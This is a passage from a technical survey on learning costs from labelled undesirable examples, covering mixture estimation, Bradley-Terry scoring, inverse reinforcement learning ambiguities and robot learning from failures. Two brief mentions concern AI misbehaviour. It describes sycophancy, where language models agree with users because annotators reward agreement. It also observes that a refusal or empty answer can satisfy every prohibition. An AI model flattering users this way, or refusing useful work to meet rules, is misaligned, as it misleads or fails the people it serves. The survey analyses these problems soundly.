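where A is that group. In the example, inspectors could check a random sample of the unlabelled trips that crossed without stopping. They would find that 46 per cent had a red light, and 0.46 × 0.65 gives back 0.30. Inspectors don't need to examine any other kind of trip, and if they can establish only an upper limit on s, the resulting estimate is still no further from the truth than the uncorrected one when the samples are large.

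*Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence* (2026) instead assumes that features are statistically independent, and searches for combinations of the observed mixtures in which this holds. Independence may be hard to justify for trajectories, since even a careful driver's speed depends on the road.

Even with irreducibility, a finite sample can show that κ is at most some value, but not that it is at least some value. Blanchard and colleagues study 1 − κ, the share of unlabelled examples that do not come from the labelled class. They construct a lower confidence limit for it that holds for any distributions, and prove that no useful upper limit of this kind exists unless the set of possible observations is finite. For example, suppose that one labelled violation in a million involves a fault that never occurs in the unlabelled traffic. If N is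 accurate, κ must be zero, because any positive share would put that fault into U. But a sample of a few hundred violations would almost certainly not include the fault.

### When the labelled examples are a biased selection

All of these estimates assume that the labelled examples are a representative sample of the undesirable behaviour in the unlabelled set, but reported failures often aren't. Suppose the traffic is unchanged, but most of the labels come from a camera that works best at night, so 90 per cent of the labelled trips are night runs and 10 per cent day runs.

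| Trip | U | Labelled N | N/U | Probability of being undesirable | Estimated D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, stops at red | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Night, stops at red | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Day, runs red | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Night, runs red | 0.15 | 0.90 | 6.00 | 1 | 0 |

The largest share that fits is now 0.15/0.90 = 0.167. The true share of 0.30 no longer fits, because it would require 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27 of all trips to be night runs, and only 0.15 are. The estimated probability that a day run is undesirable is 0.11, although every day run breaks the law. A policy that copied the estimated desirable trips would run the light on 16 per cent of its trips, all of them in daylight, and would exceed the earlier budget of 0.10.

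More labels from the same camera would not help, since the table is already calculated for unlimited data. The learner has correctly estimated which trips would be reported, but that is a different question from the one it was meant to answer. If the camera catches every night run and one in nine day runs, it catches 16.7 per cent of all trips, and a day run has a probability of 0.11 of being caught.

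Zhu and colleagues discuss a related problem in public health, where people underreport conditions such as smoking and partner violence. In the traffic example, suppose people report half of all red-light runs, chosen at random. N is then still half day and half night, and the largest share that fits is 0.30. That is the correct share of trips that ran a red light, even though people would report only 0.15 of all trips. Missing reports are harmless for finding the faults if they are missing at random. Selective reporting is harmful, and it can't be detected from the two sets of recordings alone, because the biased table is still a consistent mixture. Checking a few randomly chosen daytime trips could reveal it.

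### Ranking trajectories without knowing κ

Some uses of the data need only an ordering, for example when a learner copies the trajectories that look least like the undesirable ones. Dividing the mixture by N shows that κ is unnecessary for this purpose:

$$\frac{U(x)}{N(x)}=\kappa+(1-\kappa)\,\frac{D(x)}{N(x)} .$$

If κ is below 1, the left side increases with D/N. Ranking trajectories by comparison with the unlabelled set therefore gives the same order as ranking them by comparison with the hidden desirable ones.

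Blanchard and colleagues use this relation to prove that, among classifiers that accept the same share of undesirable trajectories, the one that accepts the most unlabelled trajectories also accepts the most desirable ones. A user who is willing to accept at most 5 per cent of undesirable trajectories can choose the cut-off using only the scores of the labelled undesirable examples. But those scores aren't enough to work out what share of the accepted set is undesirable, because that also depends on κ. If the classifier accepts 5 per cent of undesirable trajectories and 90 per cent of desirable ones, undesirable trajectories make up 2 per cent of the accepted set when κ is 0.30 and 33 per cent when κ is 0.90.

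A large κ also makes training harder. If the classifier separates undesirable from unlabelled examples less well than the best possible classifier, Blanchard and colleagues' bound multiplies the shortfall by 1/(1−κ), which is about 1.4 for κ = 0.30 and 10 for κ = 0.90. At κ = 1 the two sets have the same distribution, so the classifier can do no better than chance.

There is a corresponding result for methods that compare examples in pairs. Let R be the probability that a score puts a random undesirable trajectory and a random desirable one in the wrong order. Xie, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization*, show that if unlabelled trajectories stand in for the desirable ones, the error becomes

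$$R_{NU}=(1-\kappa)\,R+\frac{\kappa}{2} .$$

A fraction κ of the pairs contain two undesirable trajectories, and any score gets half of those wrong on average. A perfect ranking of the traffic data would therefore still have a measured error of 0.15. These false pairs add the same error to every ranking on average, so they don't change which ranking is best. This partly answers Jang and colleagues' objection to pairs constructed in this way.

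Researchers have disagreed about whether such pairs need a correction. *Semi-Supervised AUC Optimization based on Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2017) argues that ignoring them has a noticeable effect unless the labelled class is rare, and includes an extra term for them. *Quadruply Stochastic Gradients for Large Scale Nonlinear Semi-Supervised AUC Optimization* (2019) relies on a later result that no estimate of the class share is necessary. Whether a correction is needed depends largely on the loss. The constant κ/2 is exact when the loss counts ranking errors. With the logistic loss of the Bradley-Terry model, the average loss on a pair of undesirable trajectories is at least log 2 and grows as their scores move apart. Training therefore pushes the scores of all undesirable trajectories closer together, which could make the ranking worse if the model is too simple to fit the data well.

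### What the Bradley-Terry score converges to

With an unrestricted score and unlimited data, one can calculate the result of Bradley-Terry training exactly. Let s(x) be a score that should be high for undesirable trajectories, and suppose that each training pair contains one undesirable trajectory x and one unlabelled trajectory x′. Training minimises

$$L(s)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim N,\;x'\sim U}\big[\log\sigma\big(s(x)-s(x')\big)\big] .$$

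Take any two trajectories, a and b. The pair in which a is the undesirable one and b the unlabelled one occurs with density N(a)U(b), and the reverse pair occurs with density N(b)U(a). Among all pairs made of these two, a is therefore the undesirable one in a fraction

$$\frac{N(a)\,U(b)}{N(a)\,U(b)+N(b)\,U(a)}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{N(a)}{U(a)}-\log\frac{N(b)}{U(b)}\right) .$$

The loss for these pairs is smallest when σ(s(a) − s(b)) equals this fraction. A single function achieves that for every pair at once:

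$$s(x)=\log\frac{N(x)}{U(x)}+k ,$$

where k is an arbitrary constant. This is the result of Pukdee and colleagues for winners and losers from two separate distributions, with undesirable trajectories as the winners. Uematsu and Lee (2017), in *On Theoretically Optimal Ranking Functions in Bipartite Ranking*, prove a more general result about ordering: for a broad class of convex losses on pairs, the best score orders examples in the same way as the ratio of the two densities.

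The score ranks trajectories by their probability of being undesirable, because that probability is κ times the density ratio. In the original traffic example, both types of trip that run a red light score 1.20 + k. Both types of lawful trip have a ratio of zero, so training pushes their scores down without limit unless the model's outputs are bounded.

The score doesn't provide a threshold for classifying a trajectory as undesirable. A learner can calculate the constant k, because the average of N/U over the unlabelled set must equal 1. But a trajectory is more likely than not to be undesirable when its ratio exceeds 1/(2κ), and κ is still unknown. Both types of red-light run exceed the cut-off of 1.67 if κ is 0.30, but neither exceeds the cut-off of 5 if κ is 0.10.

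The score measures how typical a trajectory is of the labelled examples, not how harmful it is. When those examples are a fair sample of undesirable trajectories, any behaviour that occurs only in undesirable trajectories has a ratio of 1/κ. A driver who runs a red light at an empty junction and one who runs it and hits a pedestrian would therefore both score 1.20 + k. With the biased labels from the night camera, running the light at night scores 1.79 + k and running it by day scores −0.41 + k, although the two are equally harmful.

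Nobody judges these pairs, so how often one trajectory "beats" another depends only on how common each is in the two sets. The pairs therefore lack the human mistakes that, in genuine comparisons, could show how far apart two trajectories are in value.

Published methods deal with severity through assumptions about the labelled set. *SafeMIL*, by Burnwal and colleagues, assumes that undesirable trajectories have similar costs, which leaves little difference in severity to measure. *OSIL*, also by Burnwal and colleagues, defines the labelled trajectories as those that violate constraints by a large margin. If people do label mainly the worst violations, the density ratio can rise with severity. How steeply it rises would still depend on the annotators' habits, so the learned values would not be in the same units as a cost budget.

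### Dividing the blame among the steps

The derivation so far gives one score to a whole trajectory, whereas a cost function has to give a number to each step. If the score is a sum of step costs, without discounting, it can be written as

$$C(\tau)=\sum_{s,a} n_\tau(s,a)\,c(s,a),$$

where n_τ(s,a) counts how often the pair (s,a) occurs in trajectory τ. As with genuine comparisons, any change to the step costs that alters all recorded totals by the same amount leaves the training loss unchanged.

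Suppose that every recorded driver who runs a red light first fails to brake, then crosses the line, then drives through the junction, and that no other recorded driver does any of these things. A cost function could assign 1 to failing to brake, 1 to crossing the line, or one third to each of the three steps, and each driver's total would be the same in all three cases. But a driver who fails to brake at first and then stops before the line would get a cost of 1 under the first function, the same as a driver who runs the light, and 0 under the second. Recordings of drivers who braked late and stopped would help to separate these two functions, but more recordings of the same three steps would not.

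The potential shaping described earlier moves costs between steps in ways that are undetectable even with data on every possible trajectory. When the recordings are limited, each group of steps that always occur together adds another ambiguity of this kind.

Summing step costs also conflicts with the meaning of the label. If one violation is enough to make a trip undesirable, and people label a fair sample, then a trip with two red-light runs has the same density ratio as a trip with one, and so the same ideal score. But the sum gives it twice the cost. No assignment of step costs can match all the ideal scores, so training produces a compromise that depends on how many trips of each sort the data contain. The doubled cost may well be closer to the true harm, but it comes from adding up steps, not from the labels.

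A learner could instead copy each trip's label onto all of its steps and rank the steps directly. Xie and colleagues' theorem covers this case, in which both sets are mixtures. If a share θ_N of the steps in undesirable trips are faulty and a share θ_U of the steps in unlabelled trips are, the measured ranking error is

$$(\theta_N-\theta_U)\,R+\frac{1-(\theta_N-\theta_U)}{2} .$$

If every trip has 100 steps and running the light takes one of them, then θ_N is 0.01, and θ_U is 0.003 because three in ten unlabelled trips run the light. A perfect ranking of the steps would have a measured error of 49.65 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. A learner with unlimited data would detect this difference, but one with only a small set of undesirable trips might not.

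The theorem also assumes that harmless steps have the same distribution in undesirable trips as elsewhere. This assumption fails badly with the night camera. Night trips make up 90 per cent of the labelled trips and 45 per cent of the unlabelled ones, so a step of ordinary night driving has a density ratio of about 2. Running a red light by day has a ratio of 0.67. A learner that ranked single steps would therefore rate harmless night driving as three times as suspicious as running a red light in daylight. With evenly drawn labels, the ratios are 1.1 for the night driving and 3.3 for the red light, so the learner would rank the two steps correctly.

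Both of Burnwal and colleagues' methods train on short segments of trajectories. *SafeMIL* acknowledges that a segment from an undesirable trajectory may show only good behaviour, and relies on averages over many segments to preserve the difference between the two sets. *OSIL* adds a second training loss that gives steps from the same segment similar internal representations. The estimated cost is a simple function of that representation, so neighbouring steps tend to get similar costs. The labels don't support this way of dividing the cost among steps over any other. It is more plausible for faults that last for some time, such as speeding, than for single-step faults, where part of the cost would be assigned to the acceptable driving just before and after.

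## Theory: what stays undetermined with undesirable examples alone

Without the unlabelled set, the learner cannot compute a density ratio and has only a list of trips that somebody objected to. Suppose the driver ran a red light at night in all ten trips on the list. At least four different faults could explain all ten labels.

| Possible fault | Trips it forbids | Chance that ten labels would all be night runs |
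|---|---|---|
| Driving at night | All night trips | 1 in 59,000 |
| Running a red light | Runs by day or night | 1 in 1,000 |
| Running a red light at night | Night runs only | Certain |
| Driving at all | Every trip | 1 in 170 million |

The last column depends on how common each type of trip is, so a learner with only the ten trips can't calculate it. For that learner, all four faults fit equally well. Adding a daytime trip labelled undesirable would show that the fault isn't confined to the night. But no undesirable example can show that a trip is permitted, so no number of them can rule out "driving at all" as the fault.

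Suppose the learner also sees the unlabelled traffic from the earlier table, and that the ten labels are a random sample of the undesirable trips. Two-thirds of the night trips in that traffic stop at the light. If driving at night were the fault, the ten labels would almost certainly include some of those trips, but all ten are night runs. "Driving at all" is even less plausible, because only 15 per cent of all trips are night runs. But the same calculation also favours "running a red light at night" over "running a red light", because half of the runs in this traffic happen by day. That answer is wrong if the labels came from the night camera described earlier.

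### Keeping away from the examples

A learner might not need to know the fault if it could simply behave as differently as possible from the examples. Hoang and colleagues start from this idea in *UNIQ*, where the learner maximises a statistical distance between its own occupancy measure and that of the undesirable policy. A common distance of this kind is the total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV}(\rho,N)=\tfrac12\sum_x|\rho(x)-N(x)| ,$$

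which is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If we apply it to whole trips, a driver who stops at every red light has a distance of 1 from the ten night runs. So does a car that never leaves the garage, and so does a driver who runs red lights only by day. No policy can score higher than 1, so the distance gives no reason to prefer any of the three.

Counting single steps breaks the tie in favour of the useless policy. Suppose a trip has 100 steps, and a lawful driver differs from an undesirable one only in the step at the light. They share 99 per cent of their steps, so the lawful driver's distance from the undesirable one is 0.01, ignoring discounting. The parked car shares no steps with the undesirable trips, so its distance is 1.

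Unbounded distances have a different problem. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ N(x) log(N(x)/ρ(x)), is infinite if the policy never does one of the things in N. If half of the labelled examples show drivers running red lights by day and half by night, a driver who runs them only by day is already infinitely far from the examples. Hoang and colleagues also train on unlabelled recordings, which give the learner some behaviour to stay close to.

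### Reversing inverse reinforcement learning

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from behaviour by assuming that the demonstrator was good at maximising it. For undesirable examples, it seems natural to assume that the demonstrator was minimising the reward instead. The existing theory then applies with the sign of the reward reversed, and its ambiguities remain.

Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, restate a known description of all the rewards that make an expert's policy optimal:

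$$r(s,a)=V(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V(s')\mid s,a]-\zeta(s,a).$$

Here V is any function of the state, and it produces the potential shaping described earlier. ζ(s,a) is how much worse action a is than the expert's choice. ζ is zero for actions the expert takes and can be any nonnegative number for the others, within the limits on the reward. For a saboteur who always takes the most harmful action, the minus sign before ζ becomes a plus. Every action the saboteur avoids is then at least as good as the one taken, but how much better is unknown. For example, if a saboteur driving up to a red light can run it, stop, or reverse into the car behind, and always runs it, the learner can infer that running the light is the worst option, but not whether stopping is better than reversing.

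A saboteur who makes mistakes provides more information. Skalse and colleagues study *Boltzmann-rational* demonstrators, who choose each action with probability proportional to exp(βA(s,a)), where A is the action's long-run advantage and β is known. They prove that such a policy determines the reward up to potential shaping and changes that leave each step's expected reward the same, which is enough to find the best policy in the same environment. For a saboteur, the exponent changes sign. If β = 1 and the saboteur runs the light 88 per cent of the time, reverses 10 per cent and stops 2 per cent, the advantage of stopping must exceed that of reversing by log(0.10/0.02), or about 1.6.

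The difficulty is knowing whether the demonstrator was a saboteur. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, the procedure that turns the reward into behaviour. Every pair (p, R) has a reversed pair (−p, −R) that produces exactly the same policy. For example, the same driving could come from a driver who competently pursues a goal or from one who wants the opposite and consistently fails to get it. Preferring simple explanations doesn't help, because a short program can convert either pair into the other, which makes them about equally complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions", which it can't derive from observation alone.

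An undesirable label is an assumption of this kind about the outcome, but it does not establish what the driver was trying to do. Most drivers who run red lights are trying to reach their destination, and nearly everything they do along the way is sensible. Suppose such a driver stays in lane 98 per cent of the time and runs 88 per cent of red lights. With β = 1, the reversed model would rate staying in lane as worse than drifting by log(0.98/0.02), or 3.9, and running a red light as worse than stopping by only log(0.88/0.12), or 2.0, so it would treat good lane-keeping as the more serious fault. The undesirable trajectories in *SafeMIL* and *OSIL* are similarly close to good behaviour.

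### Demonstrators with a declared level of skill

A learner can assume only a limit on how far the demonstrator falls short of the best policy, rather than treat the demonstrator as a saboteur. Poiani and colleagues add such demonstrators to data from an optimal expert. In their simplest example, the expert chooses action A₁ and a weaker demonstrator chooses A₂. The expert's choice implies that A₁ earns at least as much reward as A₂, and the limit ξ on the weaker demonstrator's shortfall implies that the difference is at most ξ. This excludes many reward functions when ξ is small, but none when ξ is as large as any possible difference in return. Weaker demonstrators are therefore most informative when they act differently from the expert but perform almost as well, which is rarely true of failures.

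Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, remove the expert. They scale rewards to be nonnegative and sum to 1, write d for an occupancy measure, and define a demonstrator's shortfall as

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(r,d)=\max_{\tilde d}\; r^\top\tilde d-r^\top d .$$

Each demonstrator k has a declared limit εₖ on its suboptimality, and the feasible set contains every reward r for which SubOpt(r,dₖ) ≤ εₖ for all k. Adding demonstrators never enlarges this set, and a demonstrator with a limit of 1 leaves it unchanged because suboptimality on this scale is at most 1.

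One of the paper's lemmas implies that upper limits on how bad the demonstrators are can't establish that they are bad at all. A reward that gives the same positive amount to every state-action pair that any demonstrator visited, and zero to all others, makes every demonstrator optimal. It therefore satisfies all the limits, however strict they are. The feasible set always includes this reward, even when all the demonstrators are failures.

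If an undesirable label means that the driver could have done noticeably better, it is more naturally a lower limit, SubOpt(r,d) ≥ ε. That would exclude the reward in the lemma. But the condition holds whenever at least one alternative policy beats the recorded one by ε, and the label doesn't identify which one. The feasible set is then a union of regions, one for each possible alternative. For example, the label fits a reward under which stopping is best as well as one under which staying in the garage is best. A pairwise comparison selects a single region because it specifies the better option. Kim and colleagues include such comparisons as optional constraints of the form r·(dᵢ − dⱼ) ≥ εᵢⱼ.

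The paper proves that, under some conditions, poor demonstrators can be enough to ensure that the truly best policy falls short of optimal by at most δ under every feasible reward. For every reward that would make this policy fall short by more than δ, there must be a demonstrator whose limit excludes that reward. Meeting this condition requires demonstrators who cover enough different behaviour and whose limits are nearly exact for suitable reference rewards. Even when δ is zero, the result means only that the best policy is among the optimal ones. Other policies may tie with it, as they do under a constant reward.

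Kim and colleagues break such ties by choosing the feasible reward that gives the demonstrators the largest advantage over a baseline policy, which must be substantially worse than the demonstrators. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut. The best policy's average shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20. With a standard method that fits a reward to the demonstrators' choices, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. In a second experiment, a small language model learned from five demonstrators who each used one arithmetic tool correctly and made errors with the others. The learned score was higher for a correct answer than for a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five. The standard method averaged 32 per cent, which is worse than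 guessing.

These demonstrators had incomplete skills, but each was right about something, which is better than having examples that all contain the same fault. The tie-breaking rule would also be wrong for undesirable examples, since it selects a reward under which the demonstrators score well.

The paper shows why a method shouldn't treat failures as merely unreliable evidence of good behaviour. One of its constructions has two actions, one nearly optimal demonstrator and many demonstrators who always choose the worse action. The standard method treats the bad demonstrators as less reliable by giving them a lower β. With a β of 1 for the good demonstrator and 0.1 for each bad one, the paper's formula shows that 13 bad demonstrators are enough to make the learned reward favour the worse action by at least 0.5. Reversing the sign of the bad demonstrators' β would fix this case, because with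 only two actions, the one they avoid must be the better one.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

A known reward gives the learner a reason to drive unless every useful trip is forbidden. It can also reveal constraints when the examples are good. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018) infers that if an expert passes over a more efficient trajectory, that trajectory must have broken some constraint. Undesirable examples don't support the same inference. They show that certain fast trips are forbidden, but not that a slower alternative is allowed. The ambiguity grows if the reward is unknown too, because many combinations of reward and constraints can generate the same trajectories, as *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) notes. For example, a driver who avoids the motorway may dislike it or may be forbidden to use it.

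Even with good examples and a known reward, a method may not identify the fault itself. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that methods given both recover the states from which failure is unavoidable, not just the failure itself. In the red-light example, these would include states where the car is approaching the light too fast to stop. The learned constraint then depends on the car's brakes and would be too strict for a car with better ones.

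Designers can use a prior over costs to choose among the remaining candidates. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a popular prior, which forbids the smallest set of state-action pairs that explains the expert's behaviour. Applied to the ten labelled trips, this prior would forbid only red-light runs at night and leave the learner free to run the light by day. The designers could exclude that answer with a prior in which costs don't depend on the time of day, but they would then be supplying knowledge that the examples lack.

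With a default policy, the learner changes its behaviour only as much as the examples require. Suppose the default is the traffic in the earlier table, and the learner chooses the policy with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from it that never runs a red light at night. The solution removes the night runs and scales up everything else in proportion:

| Trip | Default policy | After removing night runs |
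|---|---|---|
| Day, stops at red | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Night, stops at red | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Day, runs red | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Night, runs red | 0.15 | 0 |

This policy is unique, and the car reaches its destination on every trip. But the car still runs the light on 18 per cent of trips, above the budget of 0.10, because the policy keeps every fault of the default that the examples don't cover. Methods that keep a language model close to a reference model rely on the same assumption.

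Designers can also limit which features the reward or cost may depend on. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that an expert's behaviour identifies the reward exactly if the permitted class contains no nonzero reward made up of potential shaping and the safety cost. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) considers rewards that depend only on the state, which expert behaviour determines up to a constant if the transitions between states rule out every other shaping. This condition fails if, for example, actions do not affect the next state.

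Both results assume an expert, or a saboteur if we reverse the sign. Suppose the cost in the ten night runs can depend only on the colour of the light and whether the car crosses the junction. That excludes "driving at night", but "crossing on red" and "crossing at all" both still fit the runs.

### The case for prohibitions

Cheng (2026), in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, is much more optimistic about negative information and argues that language-model developers should concentrate on what people reject instead of what they prefer. Preferences depend on the context and on many interacting qualities, so no finite set of comparisons can specify them. Prohibitions, according to Cheng, are discrete, independent of one another, checkable and stable across contexts, so they could in principle be listed in full. Each new prohibition removes some answers and never restores any, and after enough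 of them, almost every remaining answer would be acceptable.

Cheng supports this with Karl Popper's point that one counterexample can refute a universal claim, while no number of confirming cases can prove it. The argument may also explain *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. Annotators who compare answers often favour agreeable ones, so training rewards agreement. A rule against stating falsehoods would not have this side effect.

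The argument is strongest for explicit rules. Whoever wrote "Do not fabricate citations" solved the identification problem before training started, because the rule specifies the fault, which a label on an answer doesn't do. The ten night runs fit several regions of very different sizes, which counts against Cheng's claim that a single undesirable label "decisively excludes a region of response space". In Popper's terms, each labelled trip refutes the claim that all trips are acceptable, but doesn't show what was wrong with that trip.

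As Cheng says, the set of permitted answers shrinks steadily as prohibitions accumulate, but the remaining answers aren't necessarily good, since a refusal or an empty answer may satisfy every prohibition. Cheng states the convergence claim informally, without a proof, and relies on the language model's earlier training to supply sensible answers once the bad ones are gone, which is the default-policy assumption again. The share of useful answers left after the prohibitions therefore depends on the original model. If its answers are 70 per cent useful, 20 per cent harmful and 10 per cent useless, removing all the harmful ones leaves 88 per cent useful. If they are 1 per cent useful, 20 per cent harmful and 79 per cent useless, the same prohibitions leave only about 1 per cent useful.

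Some prohibitions also depend on context more than Cheng acknowledges. An ambulance driver may be allowed to run a red light, and whether revealing an address is wrong depends on who is asking. Steadily shrinking the set of allowed answers becomes a disadvantage when a prohibition is too broad, because later prohibitions cannot restore the acceptable answers it removed.

The contrast with preferences is also less sharp than Cheng suggests. Cheng objects that people may prefer answer A to B in one context and B to A in another, but these judgements don't conflict if the reward can depend on the context, as it does when the prompt is part of the trajectory. Under the Bradley-Terry model, comparisons of whole trajectories also determine every difference in return, which undesirable labels alone do not. Sycophancy is still a problem, but it arises because annotators reward the wrong quality,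 and annotators who like agreement might also fail to mark an agreeable falsehood as undesirable.

The theory does support one advantage of prohibitions, which is that they establish that at least some answers are unacceptable, whereas comparisons can't determine whether any answer is acceptable. Cheng accepts that helpfulness, creativity and tone may be hard to describe as prohibitions, and proposes to keep preference learning for them while using prohibitions for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency.

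## Control experiments with labelled successes and failures

Labelled successes show at least one acceptable way to act, which is the main thing missing from undesirable examples. Failures may still be useful if successes are scarce or never go near danger. Robotics researchers have tried several ways of combining the two, starting with the hard case where every demonstration is a failure but the robot can tell when it has succeeded.

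### Searching near a failed attempt

In *Donut as I do*, Grollman and Billard (2011) study robots whose human teachers have tried a task and failed. The robot uses the failed demonstrations to guide its search but deliberately avoids repeating them, whereas ordinary imitation would match them as closely as possible.

The robot starts from a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the demonstrated velocities in each situation as a sum of bell curves. Grollman and Billard's Donut method replaces each bell curve with a distribution designed to make the demonstrated movement unlikely and similar movements likely. One way to get this shape is to double a wide bell curve and subtract a narrow one. If a failed throw had a speed of 5 metres per second, and the wide and narrow curves had standard deviations of 2 and 1, the resulting density would be zero at 5 and highest near 3.1 and 6.9. The robot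 would try a slightly slower or faster throw, but not a very different one.

IEEE Spectrum's *How Robots Can Learn From Your Pathetic Failures* says the robot tries different things until it accomplishes the objective. The robot therefore needs to recognise success, but it doesn't need a score for each failure. PoWER, a reward-based search method that Grollman and Billard also describe, takes an average of the best earlier attempts, weighted by reward, and adds random noise. That average is undefined if every attempt so far has earned zero reward.

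The Donut method works only if the failures are close to a success. *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems* (Rai, de Chambrier and Billard, 2013) tested a version of it on a robot learning to play ping-pong. The robot learned faster from failed human attempts than with a random strategy, especially when it had many movement parameters to set. The people were trying to hit the ball, so the robot could still learn roughly what to do from their mistakes.

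### Matching successes and avoiding failures

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016) learn a reward from both successful and failed demonstrations. The reward is a weighted sum of features φₖ that describe behaviour, such as the number of red lights a car runs, and the learner has to find the weights.

Write μ̃ₖ for the average total of feature k in the demonstrations and μₖ for the average total under the learned policy, with a superscript D for successes and N for failures. The method solves

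$$\max_{\pi,\theta,z}\;\; H(\pi)+\sum_k\theta_k z_k-\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k\theta_k^2$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \mu_k^{D}=\tilde\mu_k^{D},\qquad \mu_k^{N}-\tilde\mu_k^{N}=z_k \quad\text{for every } k .$$

H(π) is the *causal entropy*, which measures how random the policy's actions are, given the states so far. Maximising it picks the most random policy among those that satisfy the constraints. The left-hand constraint requires the policy to match the successes on every feature. The middle term of the objective rewards a large gap zₖ between the policy and the failures. The last term limits θ, which would otherwise grow indefinitely.

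Solving for θ makes the effect clearer. The best choice is θₖ = zₖ/λ, which turns the objective into

$$H(\pi)+\frac{1}{2\lambda}\sum_k z_k^2 .$$

The method therefore rewards squared distance from the failures, and a smaller λ gives that distance more weight. Squaring removes the direction of the difference, so if failed drivers run one red light per trip, a policy that runs two is as far from them as one that runs none. The learner relies on the successes to determine which direction is better.

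The learned weight on feature k is the sum of a weight from the successes and a weight from the failures. The failure weight is zₖ/λ, where zₖ is the feature's frequency under the current policy minus its frequency in the failures. Suppose the current policy runs a red light on 30 per cent of trips, while every failed trip includes one. The gap is −0.7, so with λ = 1 the failures add −0.7 to the weight on running a red light. If good and bad drivers keep to their lane equally well, and the policy matches them, the gap for lane-keeping is near zero and the failures barely affect its weight. A failed trip that was competent apart from one serious fault can therefore lower the weight on the fault without penalising the competent driving.

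Shiarlis and colleagues calculate μᴺ by running the policy from the starting states of the failures, which also protects against some kinds of biased labelling. If a night camera supplies most of the failures, the runs compared with those failures will start at night equally often. The gap for darkness is then zero, so the learner doesn't penalise night driving, whereas the density ratio in the earlier example did.

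The constraints also imply that failures can't help if they start in the same states as the successes and have the same features. Matching the successes then fixes every zₖ, so the failure terms are constant and the solution is the same as without them. Failures can change the solution only if they start in different states or have features of their own, both of which the method allows.

The algorithm changes the success weights in small steps but recalculates the failure weights in full at each iteration, which can make the policy oscillate. Shiarlis and colleagues therefore start with a large λ, so that failures have almost no influence, and gradually lower it to a fixed minimum. Osa and colleagues interpret this as finding good weights for the successes before turning to the failures.

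The experiments covered a simulated robot, data from a real telepresence robot, and Factory, a standard decision-making benchmark. The simulated robot had to reach a target on a grid while avoiding a moving obstacle, and the features described its position relative to both. The combined method learned faster and generalised better to new situations than the same method trained only on successes, especially when there were few successes. This fits the analysis of the constraints, since a small set of successes leaves many starting states uncovered. The combined method also did better on the real robot's data.

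Later work changes how the reward is represented or how failures restrict it. *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses deep neural networks for the reward and still introduces failures gradually. *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) converts failures into half-spaces (regions on one side of a boundary) and combines them with the successes using Bayesian inference.

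### Blaming the end of a failed run

Feature totals ignore when something happened. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TW-CRL*, use timing to decide which states to blame. They define a *trap state* as one from which the agent can no longer reach its goal, for example because a robot has pushed an object off the table. They assume that every failed run ends in a trap state and that later states are more likely to be traps. At step t of a run with T steps, the weight is

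$$w(t)=1-\left(1-\frac{e^{at}-1}{e^{aT}-1}\right)^{t},$$

where a larger a concentrates the weight near the end. A neural network then learns a reward for each state by regression. Its target is w(t) for states in successful runs and −w(t) for states in failed ones.

With a = 0.5 and ten steps, the weight is 0.02 at step 2, 0.33 at step 5 and 0.97 at step 8. These weights aren't exact probabilities, because Li and colleagues derive their formula for a constant risk of entering a trap, then insert a risk that grows over time. Combining the separate risk at each step would give 0.15 at step 5 instead of 0.33.

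The weighting makes sense for irreversible failures, even when the mistake happens early. If the robot pushes the object off the table at step 2, that state has a target of only −0.02. But the later states, with the object on the floor, occur only in failed runs and have targets close to −1. Reinforcement learning takes future rewards into account, so the robot can still learn not to push the object off.

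But a driver who runs a red light can still reach the destination. Suppose the driver runs the light at step 2, the rest of the trip looks like any lawful trip, and 60 per cent of the training runs are failures. Ordinary driving at step 8 then has an average target of 0.4 × 0.97 − 0.6 × 0.97 = −0.19, while running the light has a target of −0.02. The learned reward would penalise the harmless driving more than eight times as heavily as the fault. With equal numbers of successes and failures, the targets for ordinary driving would cancel out, but the penalty for running the light would still be tiny.

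Some tasks have no final state that marks success or failure. For these, Li and colleagues label a run as successful if its true return exceeds a threshold. Sorting the runs therefore requires the true reward, which the learned reward is supposed to replace.

The TW-CRL experiments covered eight simulated tasks, including mazes with hidden traps. The agent started with successful demonstrations, 35 in the trap mazes, and collected its own failures while practising. In the simpler trap maze, TW-CRL earned an average return of 253, compared with 196 for the best competitor, which also used failures. In the harder one, the figures were 201 and 114. On a robot-arm reaching task, TW-CRL tied with an older method that used only successes.

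The researchers also trained TW-CRL on successes alone and on failures alone. Using both gave the fastest learning and the highest final return, with a larger advantage in the harder maze. But they describe the final performance with either kind alone as only slightly lower, so failures probably explain only part of the large lead over the competitors. Replacing the time weights with constant labels of +1 and −1 slowed learning and lowered the final return, so the timing assumption helped in mazes where failures do end in traps.

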